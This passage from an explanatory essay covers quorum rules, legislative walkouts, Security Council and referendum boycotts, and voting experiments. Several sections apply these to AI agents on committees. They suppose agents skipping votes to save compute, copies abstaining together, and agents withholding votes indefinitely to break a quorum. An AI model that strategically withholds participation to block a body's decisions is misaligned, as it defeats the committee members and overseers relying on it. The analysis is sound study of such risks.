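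If that estimate shrinks toward zero as the electorate grows, even when voters expect a tie, only people with no voting cost still vote. The option with more of these voters wins, even if most people prefer the other one. If people continue to feel pivotal when they expect a tie, many may vote, but turnout for the two sides can end up almost equal. The better option is then certain to win in the limit only if its expected margin, as a share of the votes, shrinks more slowly than 1/√N, where N is the number of potential voters. If the margin shrinks at that rate, the worse option always has some chance of winning. In one example, the better option's chance of winning levels off at about 95%. If the margin shrinks faster, each option's chance of winning approaches 50%.

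Meir and Ghalme doubt that making voters feel more pivotal would solve the swing voter's curse, because the curse comes from what voters believe about their own competence. An AI agent that skips votes to save compute resembles Meir and Ghalme's voters more than Karge's. Its abstention doesn't indicate that it knows less than the other voters, and may remove a vote that the committee needed.

### Copies of one model

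Both the jury theorem and Karge's guarantee assume that members make mistakes independently. This assumption is doubtful for agents built on the same AI model, because they may have learned the same errors and may be reading the same documents.

Suppose nine copies are each right 60% of the time. On half of all questions they give the same answer, and on the other half they answer independently. The majority is then right about 67% of the time, compared with 73% if the copies were always independent. Adding more copies cannot raise this above 80%, because the majority is still right only 60% of the time on the questions where all copies give the same answer.

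Abstention can't do much about this. Karge's method works by removing weak agents from a mixed group, but copies of one model may all be equally reliable. They may also abstain together. Suppose the three agents on the committee of nine are copies that are right 55% of the time and give identical answers to the same 19 practice questions. Their records will be identical, so at a threshold of 0.5 they all vote or all abstain. All three abstain 33% of the time, compared with less than 4% if they answered independently. To the other members, three agents abstaining at once for honest reasons could look like coordinated non-participation.

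Real copies will probably fall between these extremes, especially if they have different instructions or information. Karge leaves correlated errors and tests on language models to future work. Some of those tests would treat several lines of reasoning from a single model as separate agents, which would show how independent these agents are.

### What a ban on abstention would cost

A rule that forced everyone to vote would also prevent useful abstention. Morton and Tyran's group, with an expert who is right 90% of the time, would be right 83% of the time instead of 90%, and the accuracy of Karge's group of 50 would drop from about 99% to 73%.

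But allowing members to abstain when they are unsure gives a strategic voter an excuse. In Karge's model each agent's confidence is private, so the others could not tell whether an agent that claimed to be unsure really was. If abstainers count toward the quorum and the motion needs a majority of votes cast, an opponent who pretends to be unsure only loses its no vote. The excuse is more useful if the committee counts abstainers as absent, because abstaining can then prevent a quorum. With a quorum of 26 in Karge's group of 50, honest abstentions alone would leave the group short about 16% of the time, so a missed quorum would not be enough to show that an agent had abstained strategically.

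## What have legislative walkouts achieved?

Walkouts from American legislatures have usually delayed bills rather than defeated them. Phillips (2025), a former chief justice of Texas, traces the tactic back to colonial times in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Thomas R. Phillips*, which he wrote for a lawsuit over the state's 2025 walkout. He quotes a South Carolina governor who complained in 1748 of "a party made to go out of town purposely to break the House". He also cites the political scientist Peverill Squire's list of 59 notable walkouts between 1787 and 2013, and identifies several that Squire missed.

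### The disappearing quorum

Members of the US House of Representatives could once block a quorum without leaving the chamber, because the House counted only those who voted. A minority could stay silent during the roll call, a tactic known as the "disappearing quorum". On 29 January 1890, the House voted 161 to 2 to take up a disputed election in West Virginia, but the total was a few votes short of a quorum because nearly all the Democrats stayed silent. The Republican Speaker, Thomas Reed, had the silent members recorded as present. When James McCreary of Kentucky denied that Reed had any right to count him, Reed replied that he was stating the fact that McCreary was present, and asked whether he denied it.

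Two weeks later the House put the method into its written rules. In May 1890 Congress passed a law that taxed imported worsted cloth as if it were wool. The House vote was 138 to 0, with 189 members not voting. The 138 were well short of a majority of the House, but the clerk had noted 74 silent members in the hall, which brought the number present to 212. Importers argued that the bill had never legally passed, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *United States v. Ballin* (1892). The justices held that the power to do business is "created by the mere presence of a majority", whatever the members present choose to do. They upheld only the written rule, and said that what a Speaker might do on his own authority was a separate matter.

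Democrats dropped the rule after winning the House, and Reed, by then leading the minority, had the Republicans sit silent as the Democrats had done. The Democrats gave in and adopted a similar rule in 1894. State legislatures made the same change over time. In the Texas House today, the Speaker records as present any member who is in the room but refuses to vote. An AI agent that stays connected to a meeting but returns no vote is in McCreary's position, and a rule like Reed's would count it toward the quorum.

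After these changes, opponents had to leave the building, which Phillips calls "bolting". Wilson (2026), writing for a federal appeals court in *Texas v. Blanche*, held that members of Congress must still be physically present to count toward the quorum and cannot be counted by proxy.

### Nine walkouts compared

The table covers nine walkouts in three states whose constitutions set the quorum at two thirds of each chamber.

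| Walkout | Quorum | Who left | Time away | Response | Result at the time | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate, 1979 | 21 of 31 | 12 Democrats | 4½ days | Police search | Leaders dropped a bill for a separate presidential primary | No separate primary in 1980 |
| Texas House, May 2003 | 100 of 150 | More than 50 Democrats | 4 days | Police search | Redistricting bill missed its deadline | New map passed that October |
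| Texas Senate, summer 2003 | 21 of 31 | 11 Democrats | About 5 weeks | Fines, new special session | Special session ended without a map | Republicans rose from 15 of 32 seats in Congress to 21 in 2004 |
| Indiana House, 2011 | 67 of 100 | 37 Democrats | 34 days | Fines | Leaders withdrew three bills | Main bill became law in 2012 |
| Oregon Senate, June 2019 | 20 of 30 | 11 Republicans | 9 days | Police search | Climate bill died | Democrats tried again in 2020 |
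| Oregon Senate, 2020 | 20 of 30 | 11 Republicans | About 10 days | None that worked | Climate bill and most others died | Governor acted by executive order |
| Texas House, 2021 | 100 of 150 | More than 50 Democrats | More than 5 weeks | Arrest warrants, new special session | Special session ended without a voting law | Voting law signed that September |
| Oregon Senate, 2023 | 20 of 30 | 10 senators who each missed at least ten sittings | 6 weeks | Disqualification | Democrats cut back bills on abortion and guns | All ten lost the right to run for the next term |
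| Texas House, 2025 | 100 of 150 | More than 50 Democrats | 15 days | Arrest warrants, fines, new special session | Special session ended without a map | Map in use for the 2026 elections |

The most successful walkout was by the Killer Bees, twelve Texas senators who opposed a bill on primaries in 1979. The bill would have let conservative Democrats vote for John Connally in a Republican presidential primary and still vote in their own party's primary for state offices. The twelve hid, most of them in a garage apartment in Austin, leaving 19 senators present when a quorum required 21. The Texas Rangers mistakenly arrested one senator's brother in Houston. After four and a half days, the leadership gave up on the bill.

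Indiana's Democrats got three of the twelve bills they opposed withdrawn, including one to ban contracts that require workers to pay union dues. This delayed the ban by a year, and the state enacted it in February 2012. Oregon's Republicans twice stopped a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions by walking out, but within days of the second walkout Governor Kate Brown ordered state agencies to use their existing powers to cut emissions. An appeals court struck down the resulting programme in 2023, and the state adopted it again in 2024.

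In Texas, every bill that Democrats walked out on after 1979 became law within months. The 2021 law banned drive-through voting and 24-hour polling sites, according to The Republic's *Texas Democrats fleeing state to block redistricting vote follows strategy*. The 2025 congressional map, which President Trump had asked for, was meant to give Republicans five more seats. The Democrats who walked out over the map still counted the walkout as a victory because, they said, it started a movement among Democratic states to redraw their own maps and bought time to prepare a legal challenge, according to The Texas Tribune's *For their walkout, Texas Democrats get national attention* (2025). California's voters approved a new map that November, but the state's governor had floated the idea before the Texans left, so it is hard to say how much the walkout contributed. Despite the legal challenge, the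 US Supreme Court allowed Texas to use its map in the 2026 elections.

Nine well-known cases cannot establish a success rate. They also leave out the occasions when legislators got their way just by threatening to leave, as in George Mason's story about paper money in Virginia.

Oregon legislators both staged and threatened walkouts in 2026. Democrats wanted to move a referendum on transport taxes from November to May. On 18 February all 12 Senate Republicans stayed away, so the chamber missed its quorum of 20, VanderHart (2026) reported for OPB, the state's public broadcaster. The party gave no immediate reason. Republicans returned the next day, and the bill to move the referendum became law in early March.

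Republicans did better with a gun bill. They walked out ahead of a vote on it, and Senate leaders agreed to remove every significant change except a delay. Without that promise, said the Senate Republican leader, Bruce Starr, "there would not have been enough Republicans to operate and do business" (Nanguneri, Maldonado and colleagues, 2026, *After walkouts, budget woes and tensions over Trump, Oregon lawmakers wrap*).

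### How many have to leave

In 2025 the Texas House had 88 Republicans and needed 100 members present for a quorum, according to OPB's *Texas Democrats walked out to block the GOP* (2025). The Republicans were 12 short, so at least 51 of the 62 Democrats had to stay away to block one. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that a handful of Democrats, mostly from conservative-leaning districts, remained in Austin and that attendance hovered around 95, about five short of a quorum.

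The Texas Senate walkout of 2003 depended on every participant staying away. Eleven Democrats went to New Mexico, which left 20 senators in a chamber that needed 21 for a quorum. After about five weeks, one of the Democrats, John Whitmire, went home and said he would attend. The other ten could not block a quorum without him, and the redistricting map passed in the next special session.

A walkout in Hong Kong failed immediately because some allies stayed in the room. On 18 June 2015, the Legislative Council was about to vote on a government plan for electing the city's leader. The council had 70 seats and a quorum of 35. The plan needed 47 votes and was certain to lose, but its supporters still wanted a respectable tally, and one of them, Lau Wong-fat, was unwell and had not arrived. When the council's president refused to suspend the meeting, about 30 supporters walked out to break the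 quorum and delay the vote.

Eight others stayed in their seats, and some of them later said that nobody had told them what was happening. The 28 opponents could not have made a quorum without those eight. The vote went ahead and the plan lost by 28 to 8, although most of the council supported it. Everyone had to know when to leave, as well as agree to do it. An Oregon walkout was similarly incomplete on 18 February 2026, when four Republicans turned up in the House and gave it a quorum while the Senate had none, Philomath News reported.

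A high quorum makes it easier for absentees to block business, but it isn't essential. According to Phillips, only Indiana, Oregon, Tennessee and Texas still require two thirds of each chamber to be present for general business. Senators also fled Montana in 1890, Florida in 1891 and Rhode Island in 1924, though none of those states had such a rule when it joined the Union. A majority with a few members missing may need the opposition to reach even an ordinary quorum, as on the committee of nine.

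Some absences are hard to interpret. OPB (2025) reported that the Oregon House missed its quorum of 40 at the start of a special session on 29 August 2025 because many Republicans and a few Democrats were absent. It was the Friday before a public holiday, so some of them may have been away for the holiday rather than trying to block a quorum.

### Running out the clock

Delay defeats a bill only when the majority runs out of time. The Killer Bees left ten days before the end of a regular session, which Texas holds only once every two years. In May 2003 the House Democrats stayed in Oklahoma until after the deadline for passing House bills.

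But a Texas governor can call a special session of up to 30 days at any time, and then call another. This power defeated the later walkouts. In August 2025 the first special session ended without a map, and Governor Greg Abbott quickly called a second, as AP reported. The Democrats came back three days after it began. They could have stayed away longer, but there was no date after which they would have won.

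Oregon's Republicans had a different problem in 2026. The secretary of state had recommended rescheduling the referendum by 25 February. The legislature missed that date, but Democrats passed the bill the following Monday. Opponents then had to argue about the new date in court.

A long walkout also delays other business, which may hurt either side. The 2025 session in Texas was also supposed to respond to the deadly floods of that July. Lee and Aton (2025), in *Walkout in Texas Legislature could hinder flood improvements*, reported that the walkout had stalled this work, which gave Republicans an argument against the absentees. In Oregon in 2023, the delay put pressure on the Democratic majority. With ten days left in the session and budget bills waiting, Democrats agreed to narrow a bill on abortion and gender-affirming care and to drop most of a gun bill.

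### Arrest, fines and lost office

American legislatures generally let the members who remain compel the others to attend. They need to bring back only enough members to make a quorum. In 1787, 19 members of the Pennsylvania assembly stayed away to stop it from calling a convention on the new federal Constitution. Officials, with the help of a mob, brought back two of them, which was enough for a quorum.

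State police cannot normally arrest people in another state, so Texas legislators have gone to Oklahoma, New Mexico, Illinois and Washington, D.C. during walkouts. In 2025 the Speaker of the Texas House signed civil arrest warrants for the absent members, but most of them were outside Texas.

Legislatures can fine absent members even when they have left the state. Colonial Virginia sometimes fined absent members a thousand pounds of tobacco. Indiana charged $250 a day in 2011, and each absentee ended up owing about $3,500. The Texas House set a fine of $500 a day after its 2021 walkout, but members walked out again in 2025. The House then raised the fines and added limits on political fundraising and the possible loss of seniority and committee posts. No Texas walkout has yet tested those penalties.

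Oregon tried a much heavier penalty. In 2022, 68% of its voters approved Measure 113, which bars legislators with ten unexcused absences from serving another term. Senate Republicans still walked out in May 2023. By 18 May, nine Republicans and one member of the Independent Party had reached ten absences, but the walkout lasted until the middle of June. Measure 113 could no longer deter those ten senators, because it imposed no further penalty for additional absences. It may have more effect on short walkouts. The one in February 2026 added only one absence to each senator's count.

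Some of the ten went to court over the wording. The amendment bars them "for the term following the election after the member's current term is completed". Oregon elects senators in November, but their terms end in January. The senators argued that, read literally, the amendment let them serve one more term, because the first election after a term ends comes near the end of the next one. On 1 February 2024 the Oregon Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and applied the ban to the next term.

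The penalty applied to the senators personally and did not stop relatives from succeeding them. Voters replaced Art Robinson with his son and Dennis Linthicum with his wife. However, a Democrat won the seat of Tim Knopp, who had led the walkout. Nanguneri and colleagues report that three of the ten senators were still serving in March 2026 and could not run again that year.

In August 2025, Abbott and Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton asked the state's Supreme Court to remove absent Democrats from office. They argued that the members had abandoned their jobs by fleeing to stop the House from working. Abbott's petition named Gene Wu, the House Democratic leader. Wu replied that he had not resigned or died, and that only a two-thirds vote of the House could expel him.

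The court denied both petitions on 15 May 2026. In the majority opinion, *In Re State of Texas*, Blacklock (2026) pointed out that the constitution lets each house compel attendance and expel members. The House had used only modest measures, including withholding money, and regained its quorum in two weeks. The court did not decide whether breaking a quorum is lawful, or whether judges could ever step in if a legislature's own remedies failed.

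Justice Sullivan, concurring in *In re Greg Abbott*, was more willing to remove members in future. He agreed with the result because the crisis had passed too quickly for the court to establish the facts, but warned that the next quorum-breakers "had better be ready to pay us a visit". According to The Texas Tribune (2026), no Texas legislator has ever lost office solely for breaking a quorum. Phillips mentions an expulsion in 1870, but it followed a violent struggle against arrest as well as a walkout.

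### When an absence is not a veto

In South Korea, a boycott delayed a president's impeachment by a week, even though the voting rule gave boycotting no advantage over voting no. On 7 December 2024 the National Assembly voted on whether to impeach President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had briefly imposed martial law four days earlier. Impeachment needed 200 yes votes from the 300 members. The opposition had 192 seats and Yoon's party had 108. All but three of his party's members stayed out of the vote, so 195 people cast ballots. The Speaker declared that too few had taken part, and nobody counted the votes.

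The motion would also have failed if all 108 members of the party had attended and voted no. But eight defectors would have been enough to pass it, and because the ballot was secret, party leaders could see who went into the chamber to vote but not how they voted. The boycott therefore helped them enforce discipline, even though it did not change the number of votes the motion needed. When the party's members attended a second vote on 14 December, the motion passed with 204 votes, at least 12 of them from outside the opposition. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April.

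The Soviet Union did worse in 1950, because it gave up a veto by staying away. It had been boycotting the UN Security Council since January to demand that Communist China take China's seat. When North Korea invaded the South in June, a substantive decision needed yes votes from seven of the Council's 11 members. The UN Charter also required the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members, including the Soviet Union, so a Soviet no vote would have blocked any resolution.

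With the Soviet seat empty, the Council called on North Korea to withdraw, and two days later it recommended that UN members help defend the South. The second resolution got exactly seven yes votes. The Soviet government argued that both resolutions were invalid without its agreement. The Council had already accepted that a permanent member could abstain without casting a veto, and it now treated absence the same way. The Soviet delegate returned on 1 August and resumed using the veto, but could not undo the resolutions.

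The UN Charter did not say how to treat a permanent member's absence, so the members who stayed could choose the reading that suited them. Speaker Reed had done much the same when he counted silent Democrats toward the quorum. When a rule is unclear, members who stay away let those who want the vote to count decide what the rule means.

### Are walkouts legitimate?

The case for walkouts is that a high quorum protects the minority, and that members may use a protection the constitution gives them. Texas chose its quorum knowing that members could break it. According to Phillips, the convention of 1845 replaced the majority quorum in its draft with two thirds, although three of its delegates had themselves broken a quorum a few years earlier. Conventions in 1868 and 1875 also rejected a majority quorum. In a debate on vetoes in 1845, John Hemphill, then chief justice of the Republic of Texas,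 said the purpose of a constitution was "to take power from the majority in order to protect the minority".

Wu argued that in 2025 he represented his constituents more fully by refusing to let the House pass laws they opposed. The League of Women Voters told the court that legislators had a right to resist legislation by fleeing the state.

Opponents answer that a minority with this power can overrule the voters. *The Federalist* No. 58, written in 1788 to defend the new US Constitution, warned that if more than a majority had to be present, "the power would be transferred to the minority". Abbott also complained that a small group could stall any session until its time ran out. PBS reported that when the Democrats returned, Speaker Dustin Burrows said the minority has a right to be heard but the majority has a right to prevail.

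The Texas history is good evidence that the framers expected walkouts and accepted the risk. It is weaker evidence of a right to walk out, because the sentence that sets the two-thirds quorum also lets the members present compel the others to attend. The minority's case also depends on the bill. A majority claims the right to govern because it won an election, and that claim is weaker when the bill redraws the districts for the next one. This argument doesn't support the walkouts by Oregon Republicans, who stopped a climate bill, or Indiana Democrats, who opposed a labour law.

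Parties tend to change their position on walkouts when they move between the majority and the minority. Oregon's Democrats walked out over redistricting in 2001, but two decades later they supported Measure 113, which penalizes unexcused absences. Reed abolished the disappearing quorum, then used it himself when his party was back in the minority.

### Costs that software would not bear

Many walkouts end because the absentees tire of hotels, lose income or miss their families. An AI agent would have none of these problems. It would not need to travel, and the police could not arrest it. It could withhold its vote for a year as easily as for a day, so a governor could not wear it down by calling a second special session.

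The person or company that runs the agent would have to pay any fine. That might work well if they had told the agent to stay away, but it would surprise them if they had not. A committee could also take away the agent's vote, which is the closest equivalent to disqualification. But the operator might then supply another copy with the same instructions, and that copy would probably be much more like the old agent than Art Robinson's son is like his father.

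An agent would also miss some of the rewards that legislators get from a walkout. Texas Democrats came home in 2025 to cheering crowds and national attention, and Oregon's Republicans used their 2023 walkout to raise campaign money. An agent has no election to win, so unless its operator wants publicity, walking out is worthwhile only if it changes the result.

An AI agent may also be easier to bring back than a legislator. Whoever controls the server can reconnect it in seconds, while the Texas Rangers spent days looking for twelve senators and caught the wrong man. Under a rule like Reed's, the reconnected agent would count toward the quorum just by being present, though it still could not be made to vote yes.

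## Do turnout thresholds keep referendum opponents at home?

A legislative walkout usually works only if a large bloc of members leaves. Opponents of a referendum have an easier task because the many people who never vote already count against a turnout threshold.

Suppose a referendum is valid only if at least half the electorate votes. Of the electorate, 35% would vote yes, 20% would vote no and 45% never vote. If all the supporters and opponents vote, turnout is 55% and the proposal passes. If all the opponents stay at home, turnout is 35% and the vote is void. Turnout drops below half even if only a little over a quarter of the opponents stay at home.

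On a committee with full attendance, any majority can meet a simple-majority quorum by itself. Here, supporters would need 50 of the 55 points, or 91% of the people willing to vote, to be safe from a boycott.

A boycott can also backfire. Suppose the turnout threshold is 30%, and 35% of the electorate favour the proposal while 40% oppose it. The opponents would win if they voted, but if they stay at home, the supporters reach the threshold alone and the proposal passes. Maniquet and Morelli (2013), in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums*, show that a participation quorum can make a popular reform fail or an unpopular one pass. In their model, nobody knows exactly how many people will turn up. They prove that a no vote is more likely to help a winning reform pass by completing the quorum than to stop a reform that is one vote ahead, even when voters expect turnout to reach the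 quorum.

### When a party stops campaigning

Most people don't calculate the odds before they vote, and many vote only if a party persuades them to. *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) therefore models the parties' decisions. One party wants a reform and the other wants the status quo. A share r of the population supports the reform, but the parties don't know r, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each party decides how much to spend on getting its own supporters to the polls.

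In their worked example, a party that spends x brings out a fraction p(x) = 1 − e^(−x) of its supporters, so a party that spends nothing brings out nobody. Winning is worth 4 to each party, in the same units as the spending. If the reform party spends R and the status quo party spends S, then

yes votes = r × p(R) and no votes = (1 − r) × p(S),

both as shares of the population. The reform passes if the yes votes outnumber the no votes and the two together reach the quorum.

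| Quorum | Status quo party spends | Reform party spends | Expected turnout | Chance that the reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or below 16% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 43% |
| Above 49% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

With a quorum of 40%, the status quo party does best by not campaigning. Every vote is then a yes vote, and the reform party spends more to reach the quorum without help. It brings out about 70% of its supporters, who on average are half the population, so expected turnout is 35%. Without the quorum, turnout would have been 50%. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the "quorum paradox": expected turnout exceeds the required level only when there is no requirement. To get a turnout of 40% without causing the paradox, the quorum would have to be about 12%.

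A quorum of 25% helps the reform. No opponents vote, so the reform passes whenever more than about 40% of the population supports it. By campaigning, the status quo party could win about 45% of the time instead of 40%, but the campaign would cost more than the extra wins are worth.

The bottom row is less realistic. Turnout falls to zero because nobody in the example votes without a party's encouragement, but real electorates include people who always vote.

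Herrera and Mattozzi find that an approval quorum has the same effects in their model. This is consistent with the proof that an approval quorum never makes a no vote harmful, because that proof is about voters deciding whether to vote, while the model is about parties deciding whether to spend. Once the status quo party has stopped campaigning, turnout equals the number of yes votes, so the reform party has to reach the same target under either kind of quorum.

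### When one vote completes the quorum

Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes*, start from an individual voter who weighs the effort of voting against the chance of changing the result. They too find that quorums can lower turnout, favour minorities and sometimes work against the status quo.

Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2019), in *What are the best quorum rules?*, apply this approach to a group of nine with a participation quorum of four, where a coin toss settles ties. If W is the value of winning, an opponent's expected gain from voting no is

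W × [½ × P(makes or breaks a tie) − ½ × P(1 no, 2 yes) − P(0 no, 3 yes)].

The first probability covers cases in which the other eight already make a quorum, and the other two cover cases in which they are one vote short. If the others cast one no vote and two yes votes, the opponent's vote makes the referendum valid and creates a tie, so a certain win becomes a coin toss. If all three of their votes are yes, the opponent's vote turns a certain win into a certain loss. An opponent votes if the whole expression, plus any satisfaction from voting, is at least the cost of voting.

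The probabilities depend on what the other opponents do, so expectations can be self-fulfilling. When each member has a 5/9 chance of favouring change, the model has three equilibria, meaning patterns in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour. Opponents vote 87% of the time in the first, 35% in the second and never in the third.

### Boycotts in the laboratory

Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues tested which pattern people follow by putting 216 students at Heidelberg University into 24 groups of nine, which stayed together for 48 rounds. In each round, the computer assigned every student to support either change or the status quo. The students knew their own side and the odds, but not the others' sides.

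Each student then named the most they would pay to vote, from 0 to 100 points. The computer drew a cost at random from the same range, and the student voted if the cost was no higher than that limit. Because every cost was equally likely, the limit was also the student's percentage chance of voting. Everyone on the winning side earned 425 points, whether or not they had voted, and each point was worth six euro cents. Voters also got a 25-point bonus, which stood for the satisfaction of doing a civic duty. The bonus was larger than the cost about a quarter of the time.

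Some rounds had no quorum. The others had a participation quorum of four, an approval quorum of three, or a rejection quorum of four. Under the rejection quorum, four no votes defeat a proposal even if five people vote yes. Each group played under only one of the three quorums. The table shows how often opponents of change were willing to vote.

| Chance that each student favours change | No quorum | Participation quorum | Approval quorum | Rejection quorum |
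|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/9 | 66% | 39% | 58% | 63% |
| 4/9 | 67% | 40% | 64% | 68% |
| 5/9 | 46% | 25% | 43% | 61% |
| 6/9 | 31% | 20% | 31% | 43% |

The participation quorum reduced voting by opponents in every row, even when they expected to be the majority. It generally increased voting by supporters of change, whose turnout rose, for example, from 31% to 40% when they were a clear minority.

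A student who named a price of zero was boycotting the vote, and only the participation quorum made this significantly more common. The fitted estimates imply that a typical opponent in a clear minority boycotted about 2% of the time without a quorum and about 30% with one.

The researchers also calculated how this behaviour affects results. With three opponents and six supporters, the status quo wins 11% of the time without a quorum and 22% with a participation quorum. With six opponents and three supporters, the participation quorum lowers its chance from 89% to 84%. The participation quorum made the smaller side more likely to win in all four splits they examined. The approval quorum added four percentage points to the status quo's chance in each split, and the rejection quorum added seven to 18.

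The same researchers had published a similar experiment in 2016, also with groups of nine, and found boycotts under both participation and approval quorums, but fewer under approval quorums. In 2016, however, voting had a cost and no bonus, so an opponent who expected too few yes votes to meet an approval quorum could save the cost by staying at home and still win. If everyone has to pay to vote, the model has equilibria in which one whole side stays at home. With the bonus, some people on each side vote anyway, and these equilibria disappear under the approval quorum.

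A small effect remained in the later experiment. When opponents expected to be a clear majority, the approval quorum reduced their turnout from 66% to 58%, probably because they thought the supporters would miss the quorum. These opponents abstained to save money on a vote they expected to win, not to break a quorum.

Hizen (2015), in *A referendum experiment with participation quorums*, removed the cost of voting, so the only reason to abstain was to affect the result. The experiment, at Hokkaido University in 2007, had 78 students in six groups of 13. In each of 20 rounds, every student was randomly assigned to side A or side B. The probability of being assigned to side A was 0.51 in three of the groups and 0.6 in the other three. Each student on the winning side earned 200 yen, and those on the losing side earned nothing. If too few people voted, the vote was void and everyone earned 100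 yen, so students who expected to lose had a good reason to abstain.

| Quorum, out of 13 | Rounds | Void rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 or 5 | 48 | 0 |
| 7 | 24 | 2 |
| 9 | 18 | 12 |
| 11 | 18 | 17 |
| 13 | 12 | 12 |

The jump comes just above seven, a simple majority of 13, which the larger side can always fill alone.

Students on side B often stayed away even when this was unlikely to work. In the groups where side A was clearly favoured, side B's turnout fell from 70–90% at low quorums to 10–30% at a quorum of seven. Of the 38 students in those groups whose behaviour Hizen could classify, 21 always voted when on side A but voted only at low quorums when on side B.

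The smaller side won outright in only three of the 120 rounds. Each time, side B had seven of the 13 students and could have won, but no more than four of them voted, probably because they expected to be outnumbered.

### Boycott or indifference?

The pattern also appears in real referendums. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *Referendum design, quorum rules and turnout*, studied referendums between 1970 and 2007 in the countries that belonged to the EU when they wrote. They found that a participation quorum raised abstention by more than ten percentage points, enough to void the vote in the example with 55% turnout. An approval quorum had no such effect, which fits the later Heidelberg results. Countries choose their own rules, so some of the difference may have other causes.

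The best-known case is Italy, where a referendum can repeal a law only if a majority of the electorate votes. In a 2002 article cited by Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues, the political scientist Pier Vincenzo Uleri examined how Italian parties had learned to control referendums, with abstention as a third choice besides yes and no. According to Maniquet and Morelli, Italian referendums failed for lack of turnout in 1997, 1999, 2000, 2003, 2005 and 2009.

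They consider the 2005 referendum the clearest case of strategic abstention. The questions concerned stem cell research and fertility treatment, and the Vatican and Catholic bishops encouraged people to abstain. Only about a quarter of the electorate voted. Of those who did, about 88% voted to remove limits on research and 78% to allow fertility treatment.

It is much less clear that the boycott decided the result. Turnout was about 25 points short of the threshold, and a boycott of average size for Europe would not explain a shortfall that large. The bishops' appeal may have had a larger effect. But in 2009 only 23% voted on some technical questions about electoral law, which suggests that many Italians will ignore a referendum even when bishops don't urge them to.

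Italy held another five votes in June 2025, four on employment law and one on citizenship. Turnout was about 30%, so all five were void. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni had announced that she would go to her polling station but not take any ballot papers, which kept her out of the turnout count. Her abstention was deliberate, but turnout does not measure how many others abstained for the same reason.

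A government can also lower turnout without asking anyone to boycott. The campaign group Democracy International accuses Matteo Renzi's government of doing this in Italy's April 2016 referendum on oil drilling, by giving short notice and allowing one day of voting instead of the usual two.

The number of no votes is often a better clue to a boycott than turnout, because a boycott removes one side from the count. Herrera and Mattozzi list several referendums in which the yes vote was large and the no vote averaged well below 10%. But there may have been few opponents in the first place. Opinion polls from before the vote, or evidence of a public appeal to stay at home, would help to separate the two explanations.

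Oregon's local tax votes show that a turnout threshold can defeat many measures that would otherwise pass, whatever people's motives for staying at home. From 1997, the state required a 50% turnout for local property tax measures. Herrera and Mattozzi cite a count of 1,117 measures, of which 141 failed only because of this rule. Half of those 141 would have passed if just enough extra people had voted to reach the quorum, even if all of them had voted no. Most of the absentees may have had no interest in a local tax, but opponents who stayed at home helped their side more than they would have by voting.

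People who propose a turnout threshold often forget that it would change behaviour. After the UK voted to leave the EU in 2016, a widely shared petition called for a second referendum, with a 75% turnout threshold among its demands. Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues point out that voters and politicians would have acted differently under such a rule, so the actual turnout of 72% doesn't show that the vote would have narrowly missed the threshold. Supporters of staying in the EU could have kept turnout far below 75% by not voting.

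A successful boycott may not protect the status quo for long. Portugal's referendums on legalising abortion in 1998 and 2007 both missed the quorum, but parliament legalised it later in 2007.

### What turnout reveals about a voter

A boycott weakens the secret ballot, because going to vote becomes a sign of support. In the electorate where 35% favour a proposal and 20% oppose it, someone seen entering the polling station has a 64% chance (35/55) of being a supporter if both groups vote in full. That chance rises to 78% (35/45) if half the opponents stay at home, and to 100% if they all do.

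Staying at home reveals less than voting does, because under a full boycott 65% of the electorate don't vote, and fewer than a third of those are opponents. The rest never vote anyway. Supporters therefore lose their privacy, and an employer or party official who wants the proposal to fail can identify them by watching who goes in to vote. This pressure can also keep away opponents who would rather vote no, since their neighbours would take them for supporters if they turned out. Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães warn that the loss of secrecy allows "undemocratic forms of social and political pressure".

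Germany had two extreme cases. In 1926, 93.3% of those who took part voted to confiscate the property of the former royal houses, and in 1929, 94.5% voted to repudiate Germany's guilt for the First World War. Both referendums failed because the constitution also required a majority of all eligible voters. The ballot was secret, but almost everyone who took part voted yes, so anyone who knew that a neighbour had voted could be fairly sure how.

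A committee has the same problem if it hides how its members voted but publishes who took part. When opponents usually disconnect, anyone can infer most of the votes from the attendance log.

### From electorates to committees

The laboratory groups of nine and 13 were much closer in size to a committee than to an electorate. Hizen points out that one person can hardly affect the result of a real referendum by abstaining, so a boycott needs strong leadership or reliable expectations about what others will do. On a committee, one absence can break the quorum. Three AI agents from the same company can stay away together without a campaign, because their operator can give them all the same instruction.

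Few committees have members who never vote, so a 50% turnout threshold that would expose a referendum to a boycott may be safe for a committee with good attendance.

The students knew the odds but not the actual split. Committee members often learn the split from the debate or from earlier votes. Knowing it should prevent mistakes like the three rounds in which Hizen's larger side stayed away and lost. It should also discourage boycotts that cannot work, but it makes those that can work easier to recognise.

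The boycotts in Hizen's experiment are good evidence that people will abstain strategically even when it saves them no effort, and AI agents would save almost none. But the boycotts under an approval quorum in 2016 depended on the cost of voting, so such boycotts should be rare among AI agents unless an operator tells its agents to save computing power. An agent also has no sense of civic duty to keep it voting, although an operator could instruct it to vote every time.

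Neither experiment tested a group that votes repeatedly with the same members on the same sides, as a committee may do every week. The Heidelberg groups stayed together for 48 rounds, but the computer reassigned the sides each time, and nobody told the students that they were playing with the same people. Hizen's students also changed sides between rounds, so they had no lasting allies with whom to practise a boycott. They became slightly more likely to vote as the experiment went on, so practice alone did not teach them to boycott more.

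## Can an AI system sit on a board and count toward its quorum?

An AI agent's absence can leave a board without a quorum only if the board counts the agent as a member, and very few boards do. The best-documented exception is in Kazakhstan, where on 26 September 2025 the government elected SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund that holds the state's stakes in railways, energy and mining. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights.

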